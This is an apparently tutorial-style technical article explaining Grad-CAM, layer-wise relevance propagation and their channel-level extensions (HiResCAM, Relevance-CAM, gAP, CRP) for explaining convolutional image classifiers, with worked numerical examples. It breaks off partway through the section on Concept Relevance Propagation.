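# Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation inside a layer, and why they explain single images rather than whole classes

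## What Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation compute

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explain the output of a neural network that classifies images. Each takes one image and one class and produces a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that supported the network's output for that class. LRP dates from 2015 and Grad-CAM from 2016. Both are attribution methods, which divide an output among the inputs or inner units that produced it.

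People usually draw such maps to check whether a model is right for a good reason. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, describes a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Such a model appears to work well on a standard test, but a heat map centred on the tag exposes the fault.

A single map combines everything a layer contributed. Gradient-based activation propagation (gAP), an extension of Grad-CAM, and Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP, divide that contribution among the layer's parts. All four methods explain the output for one class on one image, so they do not show how the model recognises that class across images.

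### Inside a convolutional classifier

A convolutional neural network turns a grid of pixel values into a score for each class through a sequence of layers. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, over its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and usually adds a constant called the bias. The results from one filter form a two-dimensional grid called a channel, so a layer with 512 filters outputs 512 channels. Each cell of a channel is a unit, and its value for a given image is its activation.

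After a convolution, most of these networks apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function $\max(0, z)$, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Pooling layers then shrink the channels by taking the maximum or the average of neighbouring activations. Global average pooling replaces each channel with one number, the average over all its positions. The last layer computes a weighted sum for each class, called the class score or logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

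Much of this literature uses VGG-16, a network with 16 layers and 138 million weights. It needs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one 224 × 224-pixel image. Its last convolutional layer outputs channels of 14 × 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a patch of the image rather than a single pixel.

Both methods also depend on gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to a unit is the rate at which the score would change if that unit's activation rose slightly. Deep-learning software computes all these gradients in one backward pass from the score to the pixels. A ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where it is negative, so gradients pass unchanged through active units and stop at inactive ones.

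A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which differs from how much that input contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of future capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, but investing 1,000 in $x_1$ and 10 in $x_2$ returns 1,050 from $x_1$ and 100 from $x_2$. Each input's contribution is its gradient multiplied by its value. Grad-CAM and LRP both do a version of this multiplication inside the network.

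Intra-layer visualisation shows what each channel in a single layer contributed to the class score, and it produces one map per channel, such as a map for a channel that responds to wheels. An analysis of connections between layers measures how far a channel in a higher layer depends on a channel in a lower layer, such as how far the wheel channel depends on one that responds to curved edges. It gives one number per pair of channels.

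### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived for networks of one particular shape. In these networks global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer, and a single set of class weights follows the pooling. Write $A^k_{pq}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $p$ and column $q$, $Z$ for the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the bias, the class score is

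$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}.$$

Both sums are finite, so their order does not matter. Summing over channels first gives

$$y^c = \sum_{p,q} \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{pq} \right).$$

The bracket holds one number for each position. These numbers form the class activation map and add up to the class score. Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a plain sum, without the factor $1/Z$. Omitting this factor rescales the map without changing its pattern. Enlarging the map to the size of the image gives the heat map.

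The weights are specific to a class, so the map changes with the class. Maps with this property are called class-discriminative. On one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

The derivation fails if anything more complicated than a weighted sum comes between the last convolutional layer and the scores. VGG-16, for example, has several fully connected layers there, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. Zhou and colleagues had to remove such layers, add a new convolutional layer followed by pooling, and train the altered networks further on the 1.3 million photographs of the ImageNet challenge. These changes reduced accuracy somewhat. For their VGG network, the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. Worse, the resulting map explains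 the altered network rather than the original.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for surgery by getting the channel weights from gradients. The procedure runs the image forward through the network, picks a class, and computes the gradient of its score with respect to every unit of a chosen convolutional layer. Averaging those gradients over the positions of a channel gives one weight for that channel:

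$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p,q} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{pq}}.$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the channels, with a ReLU to remove negative values:

$$L^c_{pq} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{pq} \right).$$

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the ReLU to keep only the regions with a positive influence on the class, because they thought negative regions probably belong to other classes. They found that without it the maps sometimes spread beyond the class in question and located objects less well. Because of the ReLU, a Grad-CAM map contains no evidence against the class, and its values need not add up to the score.

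In a network with the architecture CAM requires, the gradient of the score is $w^c_k / Z$ at every position of a channel. The average is therefore also $w^c_k / Z$, and Grad-CAM reproduces CAM apart from the ReLU. (Selvaraju and colleagues state the correspondence as $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k$, which differs only by the constant $Z$.) ResNet-50 has this architecture. In VGG-16, the gradient varies across positions within a channel, and averaging discards that variation. If raising a channel's activation at the top of the image would help the class exactly as much as raising it at the bottom would hurt, the channel gets a weight of zero and drops out of the map, however active it is.

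Selvaraju and colleagues tested the maps on VGG-16 by drawing a box around the brightest region of each map and comparing it with the object's true location. With one guess allowed, Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of images and CAM on 57.2%. With five guesses, Grad-CAM failed on 46.4% and CAM on 45.1%. A guess counts only if both the class and the box are right, so some of Grad-CAM's narrow one-guess lead may come from its unaltered classifier, which is more accurate than CAM's.

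Locating an object is an indirect test, since a network may rely on something beside the object. A more direct test is to cover patches of the image and measure how far the class score falls. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between these falls and the map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a method that traces modified gradients back to the pixels. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three but still weak. The test is also imperfect, because Ancona and colleagues showed that the patch size strongly affects the result.

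### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM stops at one layer. LRP goes from the class score back to the pixels and assigns a share of the score, called relevance, to every unit on the way. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it through a constraint. The relevance of the output is the output itself, and the total must stay the same from layer to layer:

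$$y^c = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_d R_d.$$

Here $j$ indexes the units of one layer, $i$ the units of the layer below, and $d$ the pixels. This is the conservation of relevance, and it resembles the rule that the current flowing into a junction in a circuit equals the current flowing out.

Conservation does not determine how to divide the relevance. Bach and colleagues showed this with a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign, so when the score is positive, even evidence against the class counts in its favour.

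The basic rule avoids this by following the contributions from the forward pass. Unit $i$, with activation $a_i$, contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, and the sum of all such contributions is $z_j$. Each unit $j$ hands its relevance down in the same proportions, and each unit $i$ adds up what it receives:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

Suppose a unit has relevance 2 and received contributions of 3 and −1. The input that contributed 3 gets relevance 3, the input that contributed −1 gets relevance −1, and the total is still 2. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) explains that relevance passes through ReLUs unchanged and that only the weighted connections redistribute it.

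Biases prevent relevance from being conserved exactly. If $z_j$ includes a bias $b_j$, the inputs receive only the fraction $1 - b_j/z_j$ of the unit's relevance, and the bias absorbs the rest. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator $z_j$ approaches zero, and the relevance sent to individual inputs can grow without limit.

Several variants modify the basic rule:

- The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$, which damps the relevance that flows through units with a small $z_j$ and absorbs some of it.
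- The gamma rule enlarges the positive weights by a factor $1 + \gamma$ before working out the proportions, so that positive contributions count for more than negative ones.
- The alpha-beta rule shares out relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, with a fixed multiplier for each group, and at $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ it ignores the negative contributions altogether.

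In practice, people use different LRP rules in different layers. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, recommend the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers and the epsilon or basic rule for others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) assigns gamma to the upper layers instead, but also states that mixing rules gives maps more faithful to the model than any single rule does. An image's LRP heat map therefore depends on which rules are chosen.

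Relevance scores also depend on the output quantity from which propagation starts. In their review, Samek and colleagues used a picture of a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles received positive relevance when they explained the class score for "passenger car". When they instead explained the log-odds of "passenger car" against all other classes, the locomotive received negative relevance because it is evidence for a competing class.

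The same review tested LRP by removing the most relevant pixels first, filling the gaps, and measuring the network's output. The output fell much faster than under random removal on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, though LRP did better on VGG-16, whose simpler pooling suits the method. LRP was also fast, producing 204 explanations a second on VGG-16, compared with 2.4 for covering patches one at a time. This speed makes it feasible to explain every image in a large dataset.

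### When relevance equals gradient times activation

LRP divides up a score and Grad-CAM averages gradients, but the two calculations are related. For ReLU networks without biases, the basic LRP rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the activation.

The proof works down from the top. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation of unit $j$, and suppose that in some layer relevance already equals activation times gradient, $R_j = a_j g_j$. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score and the gradient of the score with respect to itself is 1. Putting it into the basic rule gives

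$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j g_j.$$

If unit $j$ is active, the ReLU left its input unchanged, so $a_j = z_j$ and the two cancel. If unit $j$ is inactive, its activation and its relevance are both zero, and the term disappears. What remains is

$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j\ \mathrm{active}} w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a_i},$$

because the sum over active units is the chain rule for a ReLU network. The same step then applies to the next layer down, and so on to the pixels.

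*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains an early proof of this equality, and Ancona and colleagues later set it in a general framework. The equality still holds when the network has biases, provided that $z_j$ includes them, but conservation fails because the biases absorb some of the relevance. The equality also depends on the ReLU. Sigmoid and softplus units have a nonzero output when their input is zero, so the ratio of output to input can become very large when the input is near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule then concentrated the relevance on a few features and produced no meaningful map.

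*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that computing the product directly involves no division, so no near-zero denominator can make the values explode and no epsilon is needed. DynamicLRP, introduced in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), makes further use of the similarity to gradients. It passes relevance along the graph of operations that frameworks such as PyTorch already build for computing gradients, so it does not depend on a particular architecture.

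The basic rule therefore also inherits the noise of the gradient. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed far more quickly from frame to frame than the score did. They interpret the gamma rule as a smoothed version of the chain rule, which is one reason to prefer it to the basic rule in a deep network. The epsilon rule stays closer to the plain product of input and gradient. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies it with $\epsilon = 0.1$ at every layer of a ReLU network, and the resulting scores resemble that product but are smoother.

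The equality also shows how LRP and Grad-CAM differ. Stopping the basic rule at the last convolutional layer and summing the relevance of all channels at each position gives $\sum_k A^k_{pq}\, \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{pq}$. Grad-CAM replaces the gradient at each position with the channel's average and then sets negative totals to zero. In a network that ends in global average pooling and one layer of class weights, averaging changes nothing, so the maps agree wherever the total is positive.

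### Two images with the same heat map

A small example shows what such a map leaves out. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels, each a 2 × 2 grid. Channel A responds to striped fur and channel B to pointed ears. For one image, A has a 4 at top left, B has a 2 at bottom right, and all other values are zero. Global average pooling follows, and the weights for the class "cat" are 1 for A and 2 for B, with no bias.

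The average of A is 4/4 = 1 and the average of B is 2/4 = 0.5, so the class score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The gradient of the score is 1/4 at every position of A and 2/4 = 1/2 at every position of B, and these are also the Grad-CAM weights. The heat map is 1/4 × 4 = 1 at top left, 1/2 × 2 = 1 at bottom right, and 0 elsewhere. The basic LRP rule gives the same two values, which sum to the class score of 2.

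For another class, with weights of 1 for A and −1 for B, the same image gives a score of 0.5. LRP assigns 1 to the top left and −0.5 to the bottom right, which again add up to the score. Grad-CAM sets the negative value to zero and leaves the 1 at the top left. Its map changes with the class, as a class-discriminative map should, but no longer adds up to the score.

If the ears and stripes swap places, so that the ears are at top left and the stripes at bottom right, the score for "cat" is still 2, because an average doesn't depend on position. The heat map also stays the same.

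| Image | Position | Channel A (stripes) | Channel B (ears) | Heat map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Top left | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Original | Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Exchanged | Top left | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Exchanged | Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, so nobody could tell from the map alone which image had stripes at the top and which had ears. Here a viewer could guess by looking at the image, but guessing is harder when several properties share one region. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three faces that a network had sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. All three heat maps highlight the region around the eyes, but they do not distinguish between the large irises, visible whites and wrinkles found there.

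In the two-channel example, the layer still contains the missing information. Channel A contributes its 1 at the top left in the original image and at the bottom right in the exchanged one, and channel B does the reverse. Adding the channels together erases this difference between the two images.

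## Splitting a Grad-CAM map into channels and following them down the network

The two cat images look alike because Grad-CAM adds the channels together, so the obvious fix is to draw one map per channel. With separate channels, we can also ask what a channel for striped fur depends on in the layers below. Answering that requires attributions that stay reliable throughout the network, but Grad-CAM's maps deteriorate quickly below the last convolutional layer.

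### Why averaged gradients fail in earlier layers

Averaging a channel's gradients loses no information when global average pooling follows the layer. In other layers, the gradients differ from position to position and can even have opposite signs. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes how multiplying a whole channel by one number preserves its pattern of high and low values, or inverts it if the number is negative. A channel with a positive weight therefore adds to the map wherever it is active, whether or not the network used it there.

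A variant of the two-channel example shows how misleading this can be. Striped fur again has an activation of 4 at top left, and pointed ears have 2 at bottom right, but the network now ends in a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each position. Stripes support "cat" only at top right and bottom left, with a weight of 0.5 at each, and ears support it only at bottom right, with a weight of 1. All other weights are zero. The stripes therefore contribute nothing at top left, and the ears supply the entire score of 2. But the four gradients in each channel average 0.25, so Grad-CAM shows 0.25 × 4 = 1 at top left and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 at bottom right. The map is brightest over fur that had no effect on the score.

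HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{pq} = \sum_k A^k_{pq}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{pq}}.$$

In the example, this gives 0 at top left and 2 at bottom right. In a ReLU network, the basic LRP rule gives the same quantity if propagation stops at this layer. The map is exact when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution, because the class score is then a sum of weights times activations plus a bias. The gradient for each activation is its weight, so multiplying the gradient by the activation gives that activation's term in the sum. This proof does not cover earlier layers, or networks such as VGG-16 that end in several fully connected layers.

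Draelos and Carin measured the error on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without average pooling. In the ResNet variant, the mean distance between Grad-CAM's map and the exact contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero by definition, because its map was the reference. Grad-CAM nevertheless overlapped the outlines of the objects slightly better (31.8% against 29.1%). Workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger for most classes. A method can therefore score better on a test of location by highlighting parts of the object that the network never used. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM's spread misleadingly suggested that a network had found lung abnormalities in the heart and body wall, while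 HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

Averaging helps by smoothing out noisy gradients. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) explains the trade-off using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each player the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the players could join. If the positions in a layer are the players and a straight-line approximation replaces the score, HiResCAM's values are the Shapley values. Grad-CAM's values don't match them exactly, but they rely more on the activations, which keep the layout of the image even when the gradients are unreliable.

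Cai's measurements show that HiResCAM's exact formula does not always score best. One measure was the average drop, the percentage by which the network's confidence falls when the heat map determines which parts of the image stay visible, so a smaller value is better. On VGG-16, it was 25.1% for HiResCAM and 22.4% for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that emphasises positive gradients.

### Replacing the weights

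Gradients become noisier with distance from the output, which is known as the shattered gradient problem. Each ReLU either passes a gradient or blocks it, so a slight change in the image can switch a few units on or off and abruptly change the gradients below them. This happens more often when there are more ReLUs between a layer and the class score.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) showed in *Relevance-CAM* how badly this affects Grad-CAM. They took 2,000 ImageNet photographs and kept those that the networks classified correctly. They then hid everything in each photograph outside the brightest half of its heat map and recorded the average drop in the class score. For comparison, they tested Score-CAM, which uses no gradients. It masks the image with each channel and weights the channel by the class score that the masked image receives.

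| Network and layer | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last stage | 23.13 | 21.89 | 21.53 |
| ResNet-50, second of four stages | 74.91 | 56.59 | 39.02 |
| VGG-16, last pooling layer | 23.15 | 21.22 | 22.42 |
| VGG-16, third pooling layer | 85.43 | 76.11 | 72.25 |

The methods hardly differ at the top of the networks. Lower down, Grad-CAM does worst in both networks. Gradients are probably part of the cause, because Score-CAM doesn't use them and does better there. They can't be the whole cause, since every method does badly at the third pooling layer of VGG-16.

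Relevance-CAM keeps the form of Grad-CAM but takes the channel weights from LRP. It adds up the relevance of all positions in a channel and multiplies the channel's activations by the total:

$$L^c_{pq} = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{u,v} R^k_{uv}\Big) A^k_{pq}.$$

The LRP rule that Lee and colleagues use passes relevance only along positive contributions, which makes it insensitive to the choice of class. To compensate, they start the target class with its own score as relevance, and each of the other $N-1$ classes with the negative of that score divided by $N-1$. Evidence that all classes share then largely cancels. The resulting map is less noisy than Grad-CAM's, but it does not divide up the class score, because it multiplies the activations by a relevance that already reflects them and so counts them twice.

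In ResNet-50, the overlap between Relevance-CAM's maps and the boxes around the objects fell only from 0.34 in the last stage to 0.30 in the first, while Grad-CAM's fell from 0.34 to 0.12. Lee and colleagues conclude that even the early layers hold class-specific information. The later layers could supply this information instead, since the weights come from them. Lee and colleagues correctly reply that each channel gets a single weight, so a map can separate a zebra from an elephant only if the channels' own patterns already do. However, a channel that responds to stripes would separate the two animals without being specific to zebras.

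LayerCAM has a different purpose. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted to locate objects precisely for systems trained only on image-level labels, and they fuse the coarse map of the last layer with finer maps from earlier ones. At each position the method replaces negative gradients with zero before multiplying by the activations:

$$L^c_{pq} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{pq}}\right) A^k_{pq}\right).$$

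Cai objects to LayerCAM's inner ReLU, which removes negative values before adding up the channels. Suppose that at one position, one channel contributes 1 to the class score and another contributes −3. The position lowers the score by 2, but LayerCAM drops the −3 and shows 1. Cai illustrates the problem with a photograph of a cat and a dog, using maps for the class ResNet-18 considers least likely, the flower "yellow lady's slipper". A good map would leave both animals dark, but methods with an inner ReLU can highlight them. This matters more for explaining a decision than for outlining an object known to be present.

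HiResCAM, Relevance-CAM and LayerCAM all end by summing over the channels, so each yields one map per layer and cannot separate ears from stripes. They do improve a layer's map, and two of them make earlier layers usable.

### Dividing the last layer among labelled concepts

In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) had already used named concepts to split the last layer's map. In a network that ends in global average pooling, each class has a list of weights, one per channel. Their method expresses that list as a sum of simpler lists, each standing for a concept such as "wall" or "sofa".

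The concept lists come from Broden, a dataset in which people have outlined and named the contents of each picture. For each of 660 objects and parts, the procedure trains a small classifier that looks at the activations of all channels at one position and predicts whether the concept is present there. The trained classifier's weights, after centring and rescaling, form the vector $q_i$ for that concept. The procedure then builds up an approximation to the class weights $w$, adding one concept at a time and choosing whichever reduces the remaining error most:

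$$w = s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n + r, \qquad s_i > 0.$$

The residual $r$ is the part that the chosen concepts don't capture. Multiplying both sides by the pooled activations $a$ of an image splits the class score into one term $s_i\, q_i^{\top} a$ per concept, one term for the residual, and the bias. Multiplying by the activations at each position instead, before averaging, gives a heat map for each concept and one for the residual. These maps add up to the ordinary class activation map.

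For one photograph that a network labelled "topiary garden", hedge accounted for 21.0% of the score, palm 7.6%, tail 6.6%, brush 5.7%, sculpture 5.2%, sheep 4.5%, flower 3.4% and the residual 46.0%. For a living room, the largest named contributions were wall (24.8%), sofa (9.3%) and table (6.3%), and the residual was 40.2%. These explanations are much easier to read than a heatmap, but they leave close to half of each score unnamed. Some of the names are also doubtful. "Sheep" and "tail" might refer to bushes cut into animal shapes, or they might be the nearest entries in a dictionary that lacks the right word. The procedure allows only positive coefficients, so if a class depends on the absence of something, that dependence ends up in the residual.

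The coefficients $s_i$ are the same for every image of a class, so they can be used to compare networks. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues decomposed "shoe shop", every network relied on "shoe", but the decomposition for VGG-16 also included "boot" and "price tag", while the one for AlexNet, an older network, included "glass" and "check-in desk". They had first replaced the fully connected layers of both networks with average pooling and retrained the networks, so the comparison is between altered models. For an unaltered network, the method can decompose Grad-CAM's averaged gradients instead, but these gradients, and therefore the coefficients, change from image to image.

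### Gradient-based activation propagation

Gradient-based activation propagation (gAP) uses the channels themselves as the parts, which removes the need for labels, and it continues below the last layer. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues introduced it in *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* (2022), and the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published the journal version in January 2023. The method works on a trained network without altering or retraining it, as follows:

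1. Choose a target $T$. This can be a class score or the activation of a single unit inside the network.
2. Compute the gradient of $T$ with respect to every activation in a convolutional layer below it, and multiply each activation by its gradient. Channel $k$ then has its own map of contributions, $C^k_{pq} = A^k_{pq}\,\partial T/\partial A^k_{pq}$.
3. Average each map over its positions, $c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p,q} C^k_{pq}$, and rank the channels by this average.
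4. In each of the top channels, find the position where the map peaks.
5. Take the unit at that position as a new target and repeat the procedure with a lower layer.

The second step gives an intra-layer visualisation, with one map per channel. The later steps connect the layers by building a tree with the class at the root, the channels that supported it on the first level, the channels that supported those on the second, and so on towards the pixels.

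In the original two-channel example, which ends in global average pooling, the maps of contributions differ between the two images that Grad-CAM could not tell apart:

| Image | Map for stripes | Map for ears | Sum of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 at top left | 1 at bottom right | 1 at top left, 1 at bottom right |
| Exchanged | 1 at bottom right | 1 at top left | 1 at top left, 1 at bottom right |

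Both channels have an average of 1/4, so they tie for first place, and the descent continues from the peak of each. For stripes in the original image, the new target is the activation of 4 at top left. Suppose two channels in the layer below feed it. One responds to dark lines, with an activation of 3 and a weight of 1, and the other responds to soft texture, with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5. They contribute 3 and 1, which add up to 4. These numbers are shares of the stripe activation, not of the class score. Multiplying them by 1/4, the gradient of the "cat" score with respect to the stripe activation, gives their contributions to the score, which are 0.75 for dark lines and 0.25 for soft texture.

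The last column of the table is the Grad-CAM map, and this holds generally under average pooling. The gradient in a channel is then the same number at every position and equals Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha^c_k$, so

$$\sum_k C^k_{pq} = \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{pq},$$

which is Grad-CAM before its final ReLU. Where the gradients vary by position, the left-hand side is HiResCAM's formula instead. In the network with separate weights for each position, the gAP maps add up to 0 at top left and 2 at bottom right, against Grad-CAM's 1 and 0.5. It is therefore more accurate to describe gAP as HiResCAM with the channels kept apart, even though it grew out of Grad-CAM. It inherits HiResCAM's exactness for a single weighted sum and also its lack of a guarantee elsewhere.

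### Checking the contributions against ablation

Ablation measures a channel's contribution directly, by setting the channel to zero, running the network again and recording how far the target falls. If no ReLU changed state and every pooling layer took its maximum from the same position, the fall would exactly equal the channel's total contribution under gAP, because a ReLU network behaves like a weighted sum under those conditions. Removing a whole channel usually changes some ReLU states or pooling positions, so the two measures can differ.

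Ablation is much slower than gAP because it needs a forward pass for each channel, while gAP needs only one backward pass for all of them. Score-CAM is slower than Grad-CAM for the same reason. Cai reports that maps for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet took 30 minutes with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and more than 32 hours with Score-CAM.

Even perfect agreement with ablation would leave two things unchecked. Ablation of a whole channel tests the channel's average and says nothing about whether its peak is in the right place, although the next step of the descent starts from that peak. And both measures can miss the same evidence. Take a score that is 1 if either of two channels is active and gains nothing when both are:

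$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2).$$

If both activations are 1, the ReLU's input is −1, so both gradients are zero and gAP assigns each channel a contribution of zero. Ablating one channel at a time gives the same result, because removing either channel leaves the score at 1. Removing both lowers the score to 0, so both methods miss all of the evidence. This case would be common in a network that stores the same information in several channels.

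Another way to compare methods is to remove the channels that each ranks highest and see which removal hurts the prediction most. This test cannot distinguish gAP from the basic LRP rule, because in a ReLU network both multiply gradient by activation and so rank a layer's channels identically. Any difference between gAP and LRP in this test must come from a modified LRP rule, such as gamma or alpha-beta, or from a different starting quantity.

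Another test replaces learned weights with random ones. An explanation that looks the same afterwards cannot depend on what the network learned. Draelos and Carin recount that Grad-CAM passed this test in earlier research, but gradient times input, computed on the pixels, still gave convincing pictures for randomised networks. They attribute the failure to multiplying by the raw image, whose outlines show through whatever the gradients are. Lee and colleagues found that their own maps for the second stage of ResNet-50 also passed, breaking down as they randomised the layers from the output downwards.

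gAP multiplies by inner activations, and those depend on the weights too. The protection is weaker near the pixels, where many channels resemble filtered copies of the image. If only the layers above such a channel are random, its activations stay as they were, and its map can still look like a sensible outline. A fair test of the lowest steps would therefore look at the ranking of the channels as well as at the pictures.

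### Looking into a misclassification

Separate channels are useful for investigating an error. Suppose a network classifies a dog as a cat. A heat map for the whole layer might mark only the dog's head, but the channel maps might show that one channel supplied most of the "cat" score and that it peaks at the ears. An investigator could then set that channel to zero and see whether the network still predicts "cat", or check whether the channel is also active for other dogs with similar ears.

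A channel that raised the score for "cat" may have raised the score for "dog" just as much, in which case it does not explain why "cat" scored higher. In the two-channel example, "cat" scored 2 and the rival class 0.5. Stripes and ears each contributed 1 to "cat", but stripes also contributed 1 to the rival class, while ears contributed −0.5. If we decompose the difference between the scores instead, stripes contribute 0 and ears contribute 1.5, which is the whole lead. gAP can use this difference as its target without modification, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

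Starting from the probability instead of the class score has a similar effect. Cai proved that the Grad-CAM map for a probability, before the ReLU, is a weighted sum of the differences between the map for the chosen class and the maps for all the others:

$$E^{\mathrm{prob}}_c = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \left(E_c - E_k\right).$$

Here $E_c$ is the map for the class score of class $c$, and $p^c$ is the probability of that class. The proof also holds for HiResCAM and, because it uses only the chain rule, for each channel's map separately. When the network is nearly certain, the probabilities of the other classes are close to zero and the whole map for the probability fades. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl, a salamander, that ResNet-18 recognised with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the map for the probability failed to highlight the animal. Mapping the difference between two class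 scores avoids this problem, provided the investigator knows which other class to compare.

### What the descent leaves out

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, and each depends on hundreds more in the layer below. These are too many to follow, so the descent follows only the top channels at each step. Even 16 per step would give 256 branches after two steps and 4,096 after three.

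Showing only the top channels discards more of the evidence when a layer spreads it more evenly. Suppose the top 16 of 512 channels each contribute 3% of a class score and the other 496 each contribute about 0.1%. The 16 displayed maps then account for only 48% of the score. Reporting this share would show how much is left out, much as Interpretable Basis Decomposition reports its residual. But the total can also mislead, because positive and negative contributions among the omitted channels may cancel.

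Showing only the top-ranked channels also hides evidence against the target. A channel with a large negative contribution ranks last, even if removing it would have changed the outcome more than removing any channel shown. The bottom of the ranking for "dog" may therefore be more useful than the top for explaining why the network failed to recognise a dog. An influential channel can also rank near neither end. If it contributes 5 at one place and −5 at another, its average is zero, though it strongly affects how much each place counts relative to the other.

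Following only a channel's peak position is more selective than ranking the channels. A channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 196 positions, and the descent continues from just one. That may be enough for a channel that responds to a single small feature, such as one eye. But for a car seen from the side, a wheel channel might contribute 1.0 at the front wheel and 0.9 at the rear. The descent then explains the front wheel and drops 47% of the channel's evidence. If a small change in the picture raised the rear wheel's contribution to 1.1, the descent would switch to that wheel, and the lower branches of the tree could change even though the evidence behind the network's output had barely changed. The problem is worst for textures and backgrounds, since grass or water contributes a little at many positions and has no meaningful peak.

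These losses accumulate with depth. A low-level channel appears in the tree only if it supports the peak of a channel that supports the peak of another, all the way up to the class. The tree can therefore leave out an edge detector that contributes modestly to hundreds of higher channels, even though it may matter more to the prediction than one that dominates a single branch. Decomposing the class score directly into contributions from the low layer gives the detector's total effect across all routes, but no longer shows which higher channels the evidence passed through.

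## Tracing relevance through chosen channels

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) traces all the relevance that passes through chosen channels. It runs LRP backwards from a class score, but at a chosen layer it passes on only the relevance of selected channels and sets the rest to zero, so any relevance that reaches a lower layer or the pixels must have come through those channels. Achtibat and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version in 2023. They paired it with Relevance Maximization, which chooses reference images that show what the network uses a channel for. Like gAP, CRP needs no retraining or labelled concepts.

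### Masking the backward pass

Ordinary LRP already uses one mask. To explain "dog", it starts from the "dog" score and sets every other class output to zero, because starting from all the outputs at once would mix the evidence for every class. CRP extends this masking to the inner layers. A condition set, $\theta$, lists the class outputs and channels that relevance may pass through. If $\theta_l$ is the part of the list that concerns layer $l$, then unit $j$ in that layer sends unit $i$ in the layer below the relevance

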